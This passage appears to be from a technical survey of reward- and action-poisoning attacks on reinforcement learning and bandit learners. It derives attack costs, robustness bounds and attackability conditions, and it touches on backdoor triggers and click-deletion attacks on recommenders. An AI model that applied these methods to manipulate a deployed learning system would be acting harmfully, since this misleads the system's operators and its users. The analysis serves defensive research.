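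Rangi and colleagues attribute the linear term to the effort of learning the transitions, and note that repeating their own attack on each learner would cost only about L√T. But estimating transitions need not take a fixed share of every run. The cost is linear because U2 keeps flipping coins until the learner has finished, even if the first tenth of the run provides enough data. Rakhsha and colleagues suggest a more gradual change from exploration to attack as a possible improvement. That would reduce the total cost, but the rewards would then change during the learner's run, so its regret guarantee might no longer hold.

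### Whether the regret guarantee survives the attack

All these bounds need the learner to have low regret under the poisoned rewards. Designers usually prove regret guarantees for an environment that doesn't change, and often for rewards in a known range. The papers deal with this in different ways:

| Attack | Do the learner's rewards or transitions change during its run? | What the paper assumes about the learner |
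|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020 | No | Low regret, or few inferior steps, in the poisoned environment |
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021 | No; each learner faces either coin flips or one fixed reduction | Few inferior steps, and a nearly best policy by the end with a certain probability |
| Rangi and colleagues, black-box | Yes, as the attacker's estimates improve | Regret of order √T without an attack |
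| Liu and Lai, known environment | No | Sublinear regret |
| Liu and Lai, black-box | Yes, as the attacker's estimates improve | Sublinear dynamic regret |

The assumption of Rangi and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion. Suppose honest rewards always lie between 0 and 1, as their theorem allows, and a learner treats every negative reward as 0. Without an attack, this rule has no effect, so the learner keeps its √T guarantee. Now suppose each episode has ten steps, and the target policy earns 0 per step in state A and 1 per step in state B. The target policy stays in A, but another action leads to B. The attacker reports a reward of about −9.1 for that action in the first step. The learner treats this as 0, expects 9 from the remaining steps in B, and leaves A in every episode. The attacker therefore has to alter rewards in every episode, which adds to the total cost, and still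 fails to make the learner follow the target policy.

To rule out such learners, the theorem would have to assume low regret under the poisoned rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues made this assumption explicitly in 2020. Their theorem is therefore sound, but it leaves open which algorithms satisfy the condition when the attacker moves rewards outside their usual range. Learners that add exploration bonuses may cope fairly well, because the bonuses mainly have to cover chance variation in the value of the best policy. Under a fixed attack that protects target actions, the best policy is the target policy, whose rewards are not poisoned.

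Liu and Lai's black-box attack on actions raises a separate difficulty, which is that rewards change over time. When the learner picks an off-target action, the attacker usually replaces it with the target action, but with probability 1/H it substitutes the action that currently looks worst. As the attacker's estimates improve, it substitutes different actions, so the same choice by the learner has different consequences in different episodes. Liu and Lai therefore assume sublinear *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode. As they acknowledge, this is a stronger requirement than sublinear ordinary regret. No learner could meet it if the best action changed at random in every episode.

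The attack of Rangi and colleagues doesn't require the learner to follow a moving optimum, because the target policy is best in every episode as long as the attacker's confidence intervals are correct. The learner only has to keep its regret against the target policy low while the rewards of other actions drift. In the one-state environment, this drift is harmless to a learner that averages rewards, because every false reward for *good* is at least m below the true average for *bad*. With several states, the learner's estimates also depend on its changing estimates for later states, and Rangi and colleagues do not examine in their proof how the drift affects them.

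Liu and Lai provide some evidence that ordinary learners can meet this requirement. They analyse their black-box attack against UCB-H, the form of Q-learning with exploration bonuses from *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, without assuming anything about its dynamic regret. The learner follows the target policy in all but a number of steps that grows like log T. Because the environment changes, their bound on the attack's cost grows like H^10, where H is the episode length, rather than the H^7 that would follow if the learner's usual logarithmic regret bound also held for dynamic regret. For episodes of ten steps, that is a factor of 1,000 in the bound, although the actual cost may be far lower.

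## Lower bounds on total cost in episodic learning

Some learners provably keep regret low even if an attacker changes the rewards by a limited total amount. This guarantee sets a minimum cost for making such a learner follow an inferior policy for most of its run, because doing so would give it high regret. If the attacker sees each action before changing its reward, the minimum is of order √T, the same order as the cost of the attack by Rangi and colleagues. The minimum holds only for learners built to tolerate contamination, and attackers can steer several widely used algorithms at far lower cost.

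### From a robustness guarantee to a minimum cost

Let ℓ be the target policy's loss in value, which is the expected honest reward per episode of the best policy minus that of the target policy. A learner that follows the target policy in N episodes loses ℓN in those episodes, and it can't make up the loss in the others, because no policy beats the best one. Suppose the learner's regret under total contamination C is at most a√T + bC², where a and b are constants. Then

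ℓN ≤ a√T + bC²

and therefore

C ≥ √((ℓN − a√T)/b)

If T is large and the learner follows the target policy in nearly all of the T episodes, the minimum is about √(ℓT/b). Quadrupling the target policy's loss ℓ therefore doubles the minimum. The table gives the minimum for a = 10, b = 1 and a learner that follows the target policy in 98% of episodes.

| Loss per episode, ℓ | Minimum C, 1 million episodes | Minimum C, 100 million episodes |
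|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 693 | 6,993 |
| 0.05 | 197 | 2,191 |
| 0.01 | none | 938 |

If the target policy loses 0.01 per episode, there is no minimum total cost over a million episodes, because the learner loses only 9,800 by following that policy, and its guarantee allows it to lose 10,000 without any attack.

In the one-state environment with the actions *good* and *bad*, ℓ is 0.5. Against a learner with this guarantee, an attacker who always reports a reward of 0 for *good* incurs a total cost of at most 20,000 over a million episodes. The minimum total cost of an attack is therefore between 693 and 20,000, and both bounds grow tenfold when T grows a hundredfold.

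Rangi and colleagues use this argument to show that their combined attack on rewards and actions has the lowest possible order of cost. The argument also covers attacks on rewards alone, which are a special case. They take the guarantee from Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, but wrongly attribute it to BARBAR-RL, which tolerates only attackers who choose their changes before seeing the learner's policy for the episode. Chen and colleagues prove it for another algorithm, BrutePolicyElimination-RL, which has regret of order √T + C² against attackers who see each action.

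Rangi and colleagues' theorem counts an attack as successful if the number of target actions grows in proportion to T. The argument also needs a stricter measure than this, because if the target policy and the best policy share their first action, the learner takes at least T target actions without any attack. N therefore has to count only episodes in which the learner follows the target policy throughout. If the target policy differs from the best one only in states that neither policy reaches, ℓ is 0 and the argument gives no lower bound.

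### A learner that allows for contamination

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) analyses a bandit algorithm that can tolerate an attacker who sees the learner's actions. The learner tries all remaining actions equally often and permanently drops those that look inferior. Its designer chooses an allowance W for the total change an attacker makes to the rewards. Changes totalling W can shift the average reward of an action tried n times by at most W/n, so the learner drops an action only if its average trails the highest one by more than 2W/n plus a margin for chance variation. With high probability, an attacker whose changes total no more than W can't make the learner drop the best action.

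In the one-state environment, the true averages differ by 0.5. Ignoring chance variation, the learner drops *bad* once 0.5 exceeds 2W/n, which takes 4W tries. It loses 0.5 on each, so the allowance makes it lose 2W in total even when nobody attacks. A smaller gap wouldn't change this total, because the learner would need more tries but lose less on each.

To make the learner drop *good* instead, the attacker has to overcome both the allowance and the true difference, which takes a total change of more than 2W + 0.5n. The required change is smallest at the first try, when a single change of just over 2W + 0.5 is enough. The learner then never takes *good* again, and the attacker can stop.

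| Allowance W | Tries of each action before the learner drops *bad* | Loss without an attack | Cost of making it drop *good* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 200 | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | about 20,000 |
| 125,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | about 250,000 |

In a run of a million steps, an allowance of 125,000 would make the learner alternate between the two actions until the end, which is no better than choosing at random.

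A designer who doesn't know the attacker's budget C can set the allowance W to √T. If C is at most √T, the allowance adds regret of order √T, which a learner may incur anyway. If C is larger, C² is larger than T, and a learner with honest rewards between 0 and 1 can't lose more than T in total. Regret is therefore at most of order √T + C² in both cases.

BrutePolicyElimination-RL does much the same for episodes of H steps. It treats every policy as an action and widens the margin for eliminating a policy to order √(HT). It uses the same episodes to evaluate many policies, so it doesn't have to try each one separately. Its computing time still grows with the number of policies, which is about 10^70 for ten states, five actions and ten steps.

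The constants in its guarantee are also large. With S states and A actions, the term for reward contamination is C²/(SAH³), so for large T the lower bound on the attacker's cost is about √(SAH³ × ℓT), up to constants and logarithmic factors. But the √T term has a factor of S² × A^1.5 × H^2.5 when H is smaller than SA. For the same ten states, five actions and ten steps, that factor is about 350,000. With a loss of 1 per episode, the lower bound is therefore zero until the run exceeds roughly 125 billion episodes. The proof shows how the minimum cost eventually grows, but it doesn't establish a minimum for runs of realistic length.

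### Learners that cost less to steer

The argument shows that some learner with order-√T regret resists every attack cheaper than order √T. It doesn't show that all such learners do. The bandit algorithm UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is a counterexample. At step t it takes the action with the highest value of

average reward + 3σ√(log t / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the action and σ measures the chance variation in rewards. The second term is a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Jun and colleagues steer this algorithm to an inferior action at a cost that grows like log T.

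*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) reduces the cost to about √(log T). After the learner tries a non-target action for the nth time, the attacker lowers that action's average reward until it is more than 3σ × e^n below the target's. The learner tries the action again only when its exploration bonus has grown enough to make up the difference. The required bonus grows exponentially with n, so the learner returns to the action only about ½ log log T times, or once or twice in the first million steps. As T grows from a million to a trillion, √(log T) rises from 3.7 to 5.3, whereas √T rises from 1,000 to a million.

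Zuo also proves lower bounds for particular algorithms, assuming a sufficiently long run and two actions with normally distributed rewards whose averages differ by g. An attack whose total cost is below the amount in the table fails with the stated probability, meaning that the learner still takes the better action in a fixed share of steps.

| Algorithm | Minimum cost | Probability of failure below it | Share of steps with the better action |
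|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | g + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1 | 0.9 | more than 1/26 |
| Thompson sampling | g + 0.1√(log T) | 0.81 | more than 1/10 |
| ε-greedy, with ε = 2c/t | c × g × log T / 6 | 0.8 | more than 1/4 |

Thompson sampling draws a random value for each action from a distribution around its average reward, and takes the action with the highest draw.

The minimum total change needed to attack UCB comes from its bonus. Once the learner has taken the target action in most steps, that action's bonus is close to zero, but the better action still has a bonus of 3σ√(log T / n) after n tries. The attacker has to lower the better action's average reward by g plus that bonus. This takes a total change of n(g + 3σ√(log T / n)), which is at least of order √(log T) even when n is 1.

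The total cost of steering ε-greedy is higher than that of steering UCB because the attacker has to offset the difference g every time the learner randomly tries the better action. UCB stops trying an action that looks bad enough, so a few very large changes are sufficient.

Those large changes are possible only if the attacker can report arbitrarily low rewards. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for a UCB learner that starts from poisoned past data, when rewards have a fixed minimum. If the target's honest average is very close to that minimum, lowering the other rewards isn't enough, and the attacker has to raise the target's rewards too. The cost is then the sum of two terms, one proportional to ρT and the other to (log T)/ρ², where ρ is how far the target's index is above the minimum. Even with the best choice of ρ, the total is of order T^(2/3) × (log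 T)^(1/3), far more than √(log T).

An attacker who doesn't know the learner's algorithm can't rely on the low-corruption attack on UCB. The √T minimum applies to any attack that must work against every order-optimal learner, because that includes the most resistant one. For bandits whose rewards may change arbitrarily even without poisoning, *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves a lower bound for attackers who don't know the learner's algorithm and gives an attack that matches it.

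### Resistance in exchange for regret

In the example with the allowance W, the cost of defeating the learner was about equal to the learner's loss without an attack. Wang and colleagues state a general version, adapted from Zuo and a 2022 theorem by He, Zhou, Zhang and Gu. If a bandit algorithm has regret R(T) without an attack, an attacker can make the algorithm's regret grow in proportion to T at a cost of order R(T). The attacker lowers only the reward of the best action, so the learner's regret limits the cost, as in the upper bounds.

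This limits what any designer can guarantee. Suppose regret under contamination C is at most of order T^α + C^β, with α between 1/2 and 1. Without an attack, regret is of order T^α, so contamination of order T^α must be enough to raise it to order T. The guarantee can then hold only if T^(αβ) is at least of order T, so β ≥ 1/α. For α = 1/2, β must be at least 2. The C² term in the guarantee of Chen and colleagues therefore has the best possible exponent, since a bandit is an episodic environment with one state and one step.

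A designer can make a learner more resistant to attack by accepting more regret. An allowance of W = T^(3/4) gives regret of order T^(3/4) without an attack and raises the cost of defeating the learner to the same order. Over a million steps, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. By contrast, an algorithm whose regret grows only like log T can't resist attacks that cost more than order log T.

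If the designer knows the attacker's budget, regret can be linear in C. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) achieves regret of order √(dT log K) + dC for K actions with d features each, against an attacker who sees the actions. The term dC matches a known lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. Sublinear attacks remain possible, because C here is the budget the designer planned for, like the allowance W. To rule out every sublinear attack, the designer would have to plan for a budget proportional to T, and the guarantee would then allow regret proportional to T even without an attack.

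Zuo accepts this and drops the aim of sublinear regret. He measures a learner by its *competitive ratio*, the fraction of the best action's reward that it earns, and gives two algorithms whose ratio can be as close to 1 as the designer likes under any sublinear contamination. A learner with a ratio of 0.99 may lose 1% of the possible reward forever, which is linear regret but may be acceptable.

According to Rangi and colleagues, Bogunovic and colleagues (2021) used a related argument for linear bandits, and it extends to episodic learning. The argument shows that there is an environment in which an attacker can defeat any no-regret learner. This limits what designers can guarantee, but it doesn't show that an attacker can succeed in every environment.

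### Changes prepared and changes made

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) proves regret of order √T + C for a learner that doesn't know C. This C can't be total contamination, because the inequality would then become ℓN ≤ a√T + bC, and every successful attack would have a cost proportional to T. In the one-state environment, reporting 0 for *good* costs at most 20,000 in a million episodes and 200,000 in 100 million.

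This is because C has a different meaning in the theorem. The attacker chooses its changes to the rewards of all actions before the learner acts, and C sums the largest of these changes in each episode, even if the learner takes another action. An attacker who sets the reward of *good* to 0 in every episode prepares a change of 1 each time, so C is a million after a million episodes. Total contamination includes only the changes to rewards that the learner receives, which is at most 20,000 here. For this attack, C therefore grows linearly with T, while total contamination is of order √T.

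Chen and colleagues also define C by the largest change to any state and action, but their stronger attacker chooses the change after the learner has acted, so it can alter the reward for the action taken and leave all others as they are. The largest change is then the change to that reward, so for attacks on rewards alone C equals total contamination.

An attacker can do far more harm with a given budget by seeing each action before deciding whether to corrupt its reward. Suppose a recommender has ten products, and every visitor would click on the same one and ignore the other nine. An attacker deletes the first 1,000 clicks. Until the recommender has shown the popular product more than 1,000 times, all ten look equally bad. If it shows each of them equally often, it loses about 9,000 clicks by showing the other nine, while the attacker makes only 1,000 changes. An attacker who had to commit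 before each visit would need to prepare a deletion for each of the roughly 10,000 visits. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any bandit algorithm with K actions, an attacker with budget C who sees the actions can cause regret of order K × C. If the attacker commits first, known algorithms limit the extra regret to order C.

A learner's random choices protect it only against an attacker who commits to a reward change before seeing which action is drawn. Many bandit algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of the action they drew, so that rarely drawn actions get a fair estimate. Di and Gu point out that an attacker who sees the draw can exploit this. If an action with probability 0.01 is drawn, changing its reward by 0.5 shifts that round's estimate by 50. An attacker who committed to the same change beforehand would have only a 1% chance of causing that shift, so the average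 shift would be 0.5.

The right way to count the attacker's cost depends on how the attacker accesses the rewards. A seller who deletes clicks from a log knows which product the recommender showed, so the relevant cost is the number of clicks deleted. The guarantee of Wei and colleagues doesn't protect the shop from this seller.

### Guarantees for episodic learners

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2021) began the study of episodic learners that tolerate contamination of both rewards and transitions. In its bound, C is the number of contaminated episodes. The table compares this bound with later results for the case where the attacker changes only rewards. It omits factors that don't depend on T or C. The last column comes from substituting each bound into the inequality for ℓN.

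| Learner | When the attacker chooses its changes | Regret | Minimum C for an inferior target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Before the episode | (1 + C)√T + C² | Order √T |
| Chen and colleagues, BARBAR-RL | Before seeing the learner's policy | √T + C | Order T |
| Wei and colleagues | Before the episode | √T + C | Order T |
| Chen and colleagues, BrutePolicyElimination-RL | After each action | √T + C² | Order √T |

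BARBAR-RL keeps trying every apparently bad policy with a small probability, so later true rewards can correct early false ones. If the attacker also changes transitions, however, BARBAR-RL's regret includes a term of order C². Wei and colleagues remove that term by running several copies of a learner, each with a different allowance for contamination, and choosing one at random in each episode. The method is designed to do nearly as well as the copy with the best allowance. Its regret of order √T + C matches a lower bound that Wu and colleagues proved in 2021.

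In linear environments, the method of Wei and colleagues achieves regret of order √T + C but requires an impractical amount of computation. Their efficient algorithm has regret of order √((1 + C)T). Against this algorithm, the minimum C is proportional to ℓ²T instead of ℓT, so it still grows linearly with time but is much lower for target policies that are only slightly worse than optimal. Reducing the loss ℓ to a tenth divides this minimum by 100.

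*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) still gives √T + C, with a matching lower bound, as the known regret rate for learners evaluated on the true rewards. It also reports a regret bound for learners evaluated on the contaminated rewards. That bound depends on how much the transitions are contaminated but not on how much the rewards are, so it stays at order √T when an attacker changes only rewards.

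Such a guarantee doesn't set a minimum on the attacker's cost, because a learner with low regret under the poisoned rewards follows whichever policy those rewards favour, which is what the attacker wants. The definition of regret also matters for bounds that look much stronger than √T + C. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of order U + √(UC), plus a term that grows like log² T, where U also grows like log² T. If this bound applied to regret in honest rewards, a successful attack would require C to grow almost like T². But an attacker can make many inferior policies look best by rewriting every reward in every episode, keeping each between 0 and 1, and the changes it prepares add up to at most HT. The bound therefore can't refer to honest rewards. Wei and colleagues note that an earlier bound of the same form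 also uses a different definition of regret.

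## A counterexample when poisoned rewards must stay in a fixed range

An attacker who can report any number as a reward can always make a departure from the target policy look bad enough to deter the learner, so the upper bounds on total cost apply to any target policy. But many learners accept only rewards within a fixed range. If the lowest acceptable reward is 0, the attacker can make an action look worthless but not harmful. Rangi and colleagues give a small example in which every attack that protects target actions fails because of this limit.

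Such limits are common even where nobody intends them as a defence. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that reward functions have natural upper and lower limits, and that many implementations clip or normalise rewards before the learner uses them. If the range is 0 to 1, clipping turns a false reward of −8.6 into 0. A designer can also flag every reward outside the genuine range without causing false alarms, because genuine rewards never fall outside it. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, similarly note that an attack that reports −H for unwanted actions in episodes of H steps would work but would be easy to detect.

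### An environment where the target policy always loses

Rangi and colleagues use an environment with two states, and each episode lasts two steps. In either state, the learner can stay or switch to the other state. The reward for staying is 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and the reward for switching is 1 in both. The target policy is to stay in both states. The attacker can report any reward between 0 and 1 for switching, but can't change the rewards for staying.

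A learner that starts in state 1 and follows the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it instead switches to state 2 and then stays there, the attacker can cut its first reward from 1 to 0, but the second reward is still 0.6. Switching therefore earns at least 0.6, which is at least 0.1 more than the target policy earns.

Knowing the environment or the learner's internal state doesn't help the attacker, because it can't change either the 0.5 or the 0.6. The obstacle arises only at the first step in state 1. If the attacker reports a reward of 0 for every switch, staying is the better action in state 1 at the second step and in state 2 at both steps.

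Reporting 0 for every switch would also require changing many rewards, because the learner keeps switching. If its regret under these rewards is at most 10,000 over a million episodes that start in state 1, it stays at the first step in at most 100,000 of them. The attacker changes a reward from 1 to 0 in each of the others, which number at least 900,000.

Longer episodes make the target policy lose by more. Over ten steps, staying in state 1 earns 2.5, while switching once and then staying in state 2 earns at least 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. To make the target policy better, the attacker would have to report a reward below −2.9 for the switch.

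### Changing one condition at a time

Rangi and colleagues calculate only the two-step case. The variants in the table are new calculations using their numbers. The third column gives the total reward for switching first and then staying in state 2. The attack can succeed only if this total is below 0.5.

| Condition | Reports used in the example | Switching, then staying | Can the attacker install the target policy? | Total contamination |
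|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original restrictions | 0 for switching | 0.6 | No | – |
| Rewards may be negative | −0.2 for switching from state 1 | 0.4 | Yes | Sublinear |
| The attacker may change the reward for staying in state 2, where some episodes start | 0 for switching; 0.4 for staying in state 2 at the second step | 0.4 | Yes | Linear |
| Every episode starts in state 1, but the reward for staying in state 2 remains protected | 0 for switching | 0.6 | No | – |
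| Every episode starts in state 1, and protection covers only states on the target policy's path | 0 for switching; 0.25 for staying in state 2 | 0.25 | Yes | Sublinear |

If rewards may be negative, any reported reward below −0.1 for switching from state 1 is enough to make the target policy optimal. Reporting −0.2 gives the target policy a lead of 0.1 and changes the reward by 1.2. If the learner's regret under these rewards is again 10,000 over a million episodes, the learner takes at most 100,000 off-target actions on average, and the expected total contamination is at most 120,000.

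If the attacker may change the reward for staying in state 2, it can keep all rewards between 0 and 1. But when half of all episodes start in state 2, a learner that follows the target policy keeps collecting that reward, so lowering it by 0.2 at the second step adds 100,000 to total contamination for every million episodes. The attacker can't avoid this by lowering the reward only for learners that have just arrived from state 1, because a learner that averages rewards by state and step would combine those few low rewards with many unaltered ones, and its estimate would return to about 0.6.

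However, the linear part of the attack cost isn't always large. If only 1% of episodes start in state 2, these changes add 2,000 per million episodes. With regret of 10√T, the attacker's response to off-target behaviour could add as much as 120,000 in the first million. Because the bound on that response grows with √T, the linear part would exceed it only after about 3.6 billion episodes.

When every episode starts in state 1, the target policy never visits state 2, so changing the reward for staying there adds no contamination once the learner follows the target policy. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore protect target actions only in states that the target policy visits. Under the reported rewards in the last row of the table, the target action is better by 0.25 in both states and at both steps, so the attack also meets the stricter definition of success that Rangi and colleagues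 use. The attacker changes rewards only in episodes where the learner departs from the target policy, and expected total contamination is at most 54,000 when regret is 10,000.

Rangi and colleagues allow the starting state to be fixed or random, and their proof is correct in both cases because they protect target actions everywhere. If every episode starts in state 1, however, their example doesn't show that an attack with sublinear cost is impossible. For learners that average their rewards, it shows this only if a fixed share of episodes starts in state 2.

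An attacker who can set every reward to any value in the range can install any target policy by reporting 1 for target actions and 0 for all others. An attacker who can change rewards in only some states may not be able to. Rathbun and colleagues study *backdoor* attacks, which aim to make the learner take a target action whenever a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, appears. In one of their examples, the target action ends the episode, while the other action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. At γ = 0.9 those later rewards are worth 9. The attacker can change rewards only while the trigger is present, so it can raise the value of the target action to 1 but can't reduce the later rewards.

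### Which target policies remain possible

Theorem 1 of Rangi and colleagues states that there is an environment and a target policy for which no attack on rewards can succeed under their restrictions. It doesn't state that every target policy is safe when rewards have a fixed range. In the one-state environment with rewards of 1 for *good* and 0.5 for *bad*, for example, reporting 0 for *good* makes the learner prefer *bad*. The paper's summary table is broader than the theorem, because it lists reward manipulation with bounded rewards simply as "infeasible".

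To decide a particular case with all target actions protected, it is enough to test one attack, the one that reports 0 for every non-target action. No other permitted attack makes departures less attractive, and none changes the value of the target policy. Let V(s, h) be the honest expected reward from following the target policy from state s at step h until the end of the episode. The attack succeeds if and only if, for every state, step and non-target action,

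V(s, h) > the expected value of V(next state, h + 1) after that action

The condition is necessary because a departure followed by the target policy always earns at least the right-hand side. It is also sufficient. Every target action earns more than 0 at the last step and, by backward induction, the target policy is the best continuation at each step, so a departure earns only the right-hand side. The condition fails in the counterexample because V is 0.5 in state 1 at the first step and 0.6 in state 2 at the second.

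If the learner's action doesn't affect the next state, the target action and its alternatives lead to the same future reward, so the target action only needs a positive reward of its own. An attacker can therefore use positive rewards to install any target policy in a shop's recommender if the next visitor doesn't depend on what the recommender shows. The fixed range protects the learner only if some action outside the target policy leads to states where the target policy earns more.

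A simpler sufficient condition doesn't require knowing the transitions. At step h, following the target policy earns at least H − h + 1 times the lowest reward of any target action. After a departure, the learner earns at most H − h times the highest reward of any target action. Comparing these amounts at the first step, where the condition is strictest, gives

lowest target reward > (H − 1) × (highest target reward − lowest target reward)

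When this holds, the target action has a margin everywhere equal to the left side minus the right side. The attacker leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged and changes every other reward by at most 1, so total contamination is at most the regret divided by that margin.

The counterexample fails the condition, which would require 0.25 to be greater than 0.35. The condition is harder to meet in longer episodes. If the highest target reward is 0.6, the lowest must be above 0.54 for ten steps and above 0.594 for a hundred. Many target policies that fail this condition still pass the exact test, because a single departure from the policy seldom takes the learner from the worst state to the best.

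Liu and Lai published a similar sufficient condition in 2023 for several learners in the same environment. For a single learner, it requires each target reward to exceed H − h times the difference between the highest and lowest rewards of all target and non-target actions. This is stricter than necessary, because the attacker replaces the non-target rewards. In the one-state environment with two-step episodes, their condition fails because 0.5 isn't greater than 1 × 0.5. The condition based on target rewards holds because the only target reward is 0.5, so the difference between the highest and lowest target rewards is 0. Liu and Lai acknowledge that their condition may be too strict to hold in practice.

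The exact test also shows how much a tighter range would protect the learner. If the lowest acceptable reward is f instead of 0, the right-hand side increases by f. In the one-state environment, if a designer rejected every reward below 0.5, the attacker could not make *good* look worse than *bad* while leaving the reward for *bad* unchanged. This works only if honest rewards never fall below 0.5. A shop that counts clicks can't raise the lower limit above 0, because many visitors don't click.

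### Attackers who can also replace actions

Rangi and colleagues also consider an attacker who replaces the learner's chosen action before it takes effect but doesn't change the rewards. This attacker can't succeed in the same two-state environment. When the learner chooses to switch from state 1, the attacker can allow it, for a total of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, or make the learner stay, for a total of 0.5, the same as under the target policy. Switching therefore looks at least as good as staying.

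The attacker needs a worse action to substitute, and state 1 has none. The 2021 paper by Liu and Lai states that its attack on actions works only if, in every state and at every step, some action has a lower value than the target action, assuming the learner follows the target policy afterwards.

An attacker who can change both rewards and actions doesn't need a worse action to be available. It can make any departure from the target policy lead to the same next states as the target action, and report a reward of 0 for the departure. The learner then loses the target action's reward at that step and gains nothing later. In the counterexample, trying to switch from state 1 earns 0 now and 0.25 at the next step, while staying twice earns 0.5. The target action is better by the amount of its own reward, so it is strictly better whenever that reward is positive.

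Theorem 2 of Rangi and colleagues uses this to prove that a combined attack succeeds against any learner whose regret is of order √T. The attacker doesn't have to know the rewards, the transitions or the learner's algorithm. The number of changed rewards, the total change to rewards and the number of replaced actions are each at most of order

√T × H^α / smallest average reward of any target action

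up to logarithmic factors, where H^α describes how the learner's regret grows with episode length. The poisoned environment is an ordinary, unchanging one with rewards between 0 and 1. A regret guarantee that covers all such environments therefore still holds, which isn't assured for attacks that report very negative rewards.

In the two-state environment, the smallest target reward is 0.25. With a regret of 10,000 over a million episodes, the learner takes at most 40,000 off-target actions on average, and the attacker replaces each of them. If the smallest target reward were 0.01, the limit would be a million, or half of the learner's steps.

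The theorem's bound on the total change to rewards is looser than necessary. When the learner departs from the target action, the attacker substitutes that action, the environment generates its reward, and the attacker changes the reward to 0. The average change therefore equals what the learner loses by departing, so the expected total change over the run equals the learner's regret, which is at most 10,000 here. Only the number of replaced actions depends on the smallest target reward.

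The 2023 paper by Liu and Lai extends the combined attack to several learners and gives the same reason for its success, that the next state no longer depends on what the learners choose. The attack requires much greater access than falsifying feedback does. A seller who pays for clicks can't change which product the recommender displays. An attacker who can replace the learner's actions could have the target policy carried out from the first episode, whatever the learner preferred. If the attacker also changes the rewards, the learner's own choices gradually come to match the target policy, so the attacker has to replace fewer of them as the run continues.

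## A necessary and sufficient test for linear environments

A learner that keeps a table has a separate entry for every action, so an attacker can lower one action's reward without changing another's. Large environments have too many states for a table, so learners often estimate rewards from a few numerical features of each state and action. A false reward for one action then shifts the estimates for every action with related features, which may include the target action.

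Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into a test for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in the features. They compute the largest margin, m*, that an attacker can give the target policy, and claim that a sublinear attack exists if and only if m* is positive. The claim is close to correct, but their proofs for positive and negative m* each have a gap, and the claim can fail when m* is zero.

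### Shared features in environments with one state

Suppose a shop's recommender describes each product only by its discount and estimates the chance of a click as a weight times the discount. The rival's product is 40% off and the seller's is 20% off. The true weight is 1, so visitors click on the rival's product with probability 0.4 and the seller's with probability 0.2. The seller deletes clicks on the rival's product until the recommender lowers the weight to 0.5. The estimates fall to 0.2 and 0.1, so the recommender still ranks the rival's product first.

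The seller's product can rank first only if the weight is negative, and then its estimated click rate is negative too. Once the recommender showed the product regularly, honest clicks would pull the weight back towards 1. To stop that, the seller would have to falsify feedback on his own product at nearly every step, so the total cost would grow in proportion to time.

A second feature, equal to 1 for the rival's brand and 0 for the seller's, removes the obstacle. If the false rewards fit a weight of 1 for the discount and −0.3 for the brand, the estimates are 0.1 for the rival's product and 0.2 for the seller's. The seller's estimate matches the honest clicks on its product.

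Several actions can also block a target jointly. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three actions, with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). With true weights (1, 1), the rewards are 1, 3 and 1, and the target is the first action. The features of the other two add up to four times the target's, so their rewards must add up to four times the target's reward. If the target's reward stays at 1, the other two average 2, so at least one of them exceeds the target's by 1 or more. Without the third action the attack is easy, because weights of (−2, 1) keep the target's reward at 1 and lower the second action's to 0.

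In their general test, Wang and colleagues search for a weight vector of length at most 1 that leaves the target's reward unchanged and gives every other action a reward at least m lower. They prove that if the largest possible m is positive, an attack with sublinear total cost can steer every no-regret learner to the target. If it isn't, such an attack fails against at least one standard learner, LinUCB, which fits the weights by regression and adds exploration bonuses.

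In an ordinary bandit, where every action has its own feature, Wang and colleagues conclude that every target is attackable. Their proof lowers the other actions' rewards as far as necessary, which can violate their own limit on the length of the weight vector. If the target's unpoisoned reward is −0.8, every other action's reward has to be below −0.8, which makes the weight vector longer than 1.13. The conclusion holds for targets whose unpoisoned reward isn't negative.

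*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that choose several items at once, such as a list of products, and observe an outcome for each item. The attacker sets the outcomes of all items outside the target list to 0 and leaves the outcomes of items on the list unchanged. The environment is attackable if the target list then earns more than every other list, and not attackable if some other list earns more.

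The second case can arise when two choices share an item. Suppose visitors always look at the top of a page but look at the bottom only half the time, and they click on a certain product with probability 0.4 when they see it. If the attacker's target is to show the product at the bottom, the target's expected reward is 0.2, while showing it at the top has an expected reward of 0.4. Both rewards depend on the same click probability, which the attacker has to leave unchanged, so the target's reward stays 0.2 lower.

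There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten products out of 50, and an attack that treated each list as a separate action could cost more than the whole run. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore count an environment as attackable only if the attack starts to work after a number of rounds polynomial in the number of items and in 1/p, where p is the smallest probability that a chosen list reveals one of its items. Against CUCB, a standard learner for such problems, their attack's cost grows like log T.

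### The program for many states

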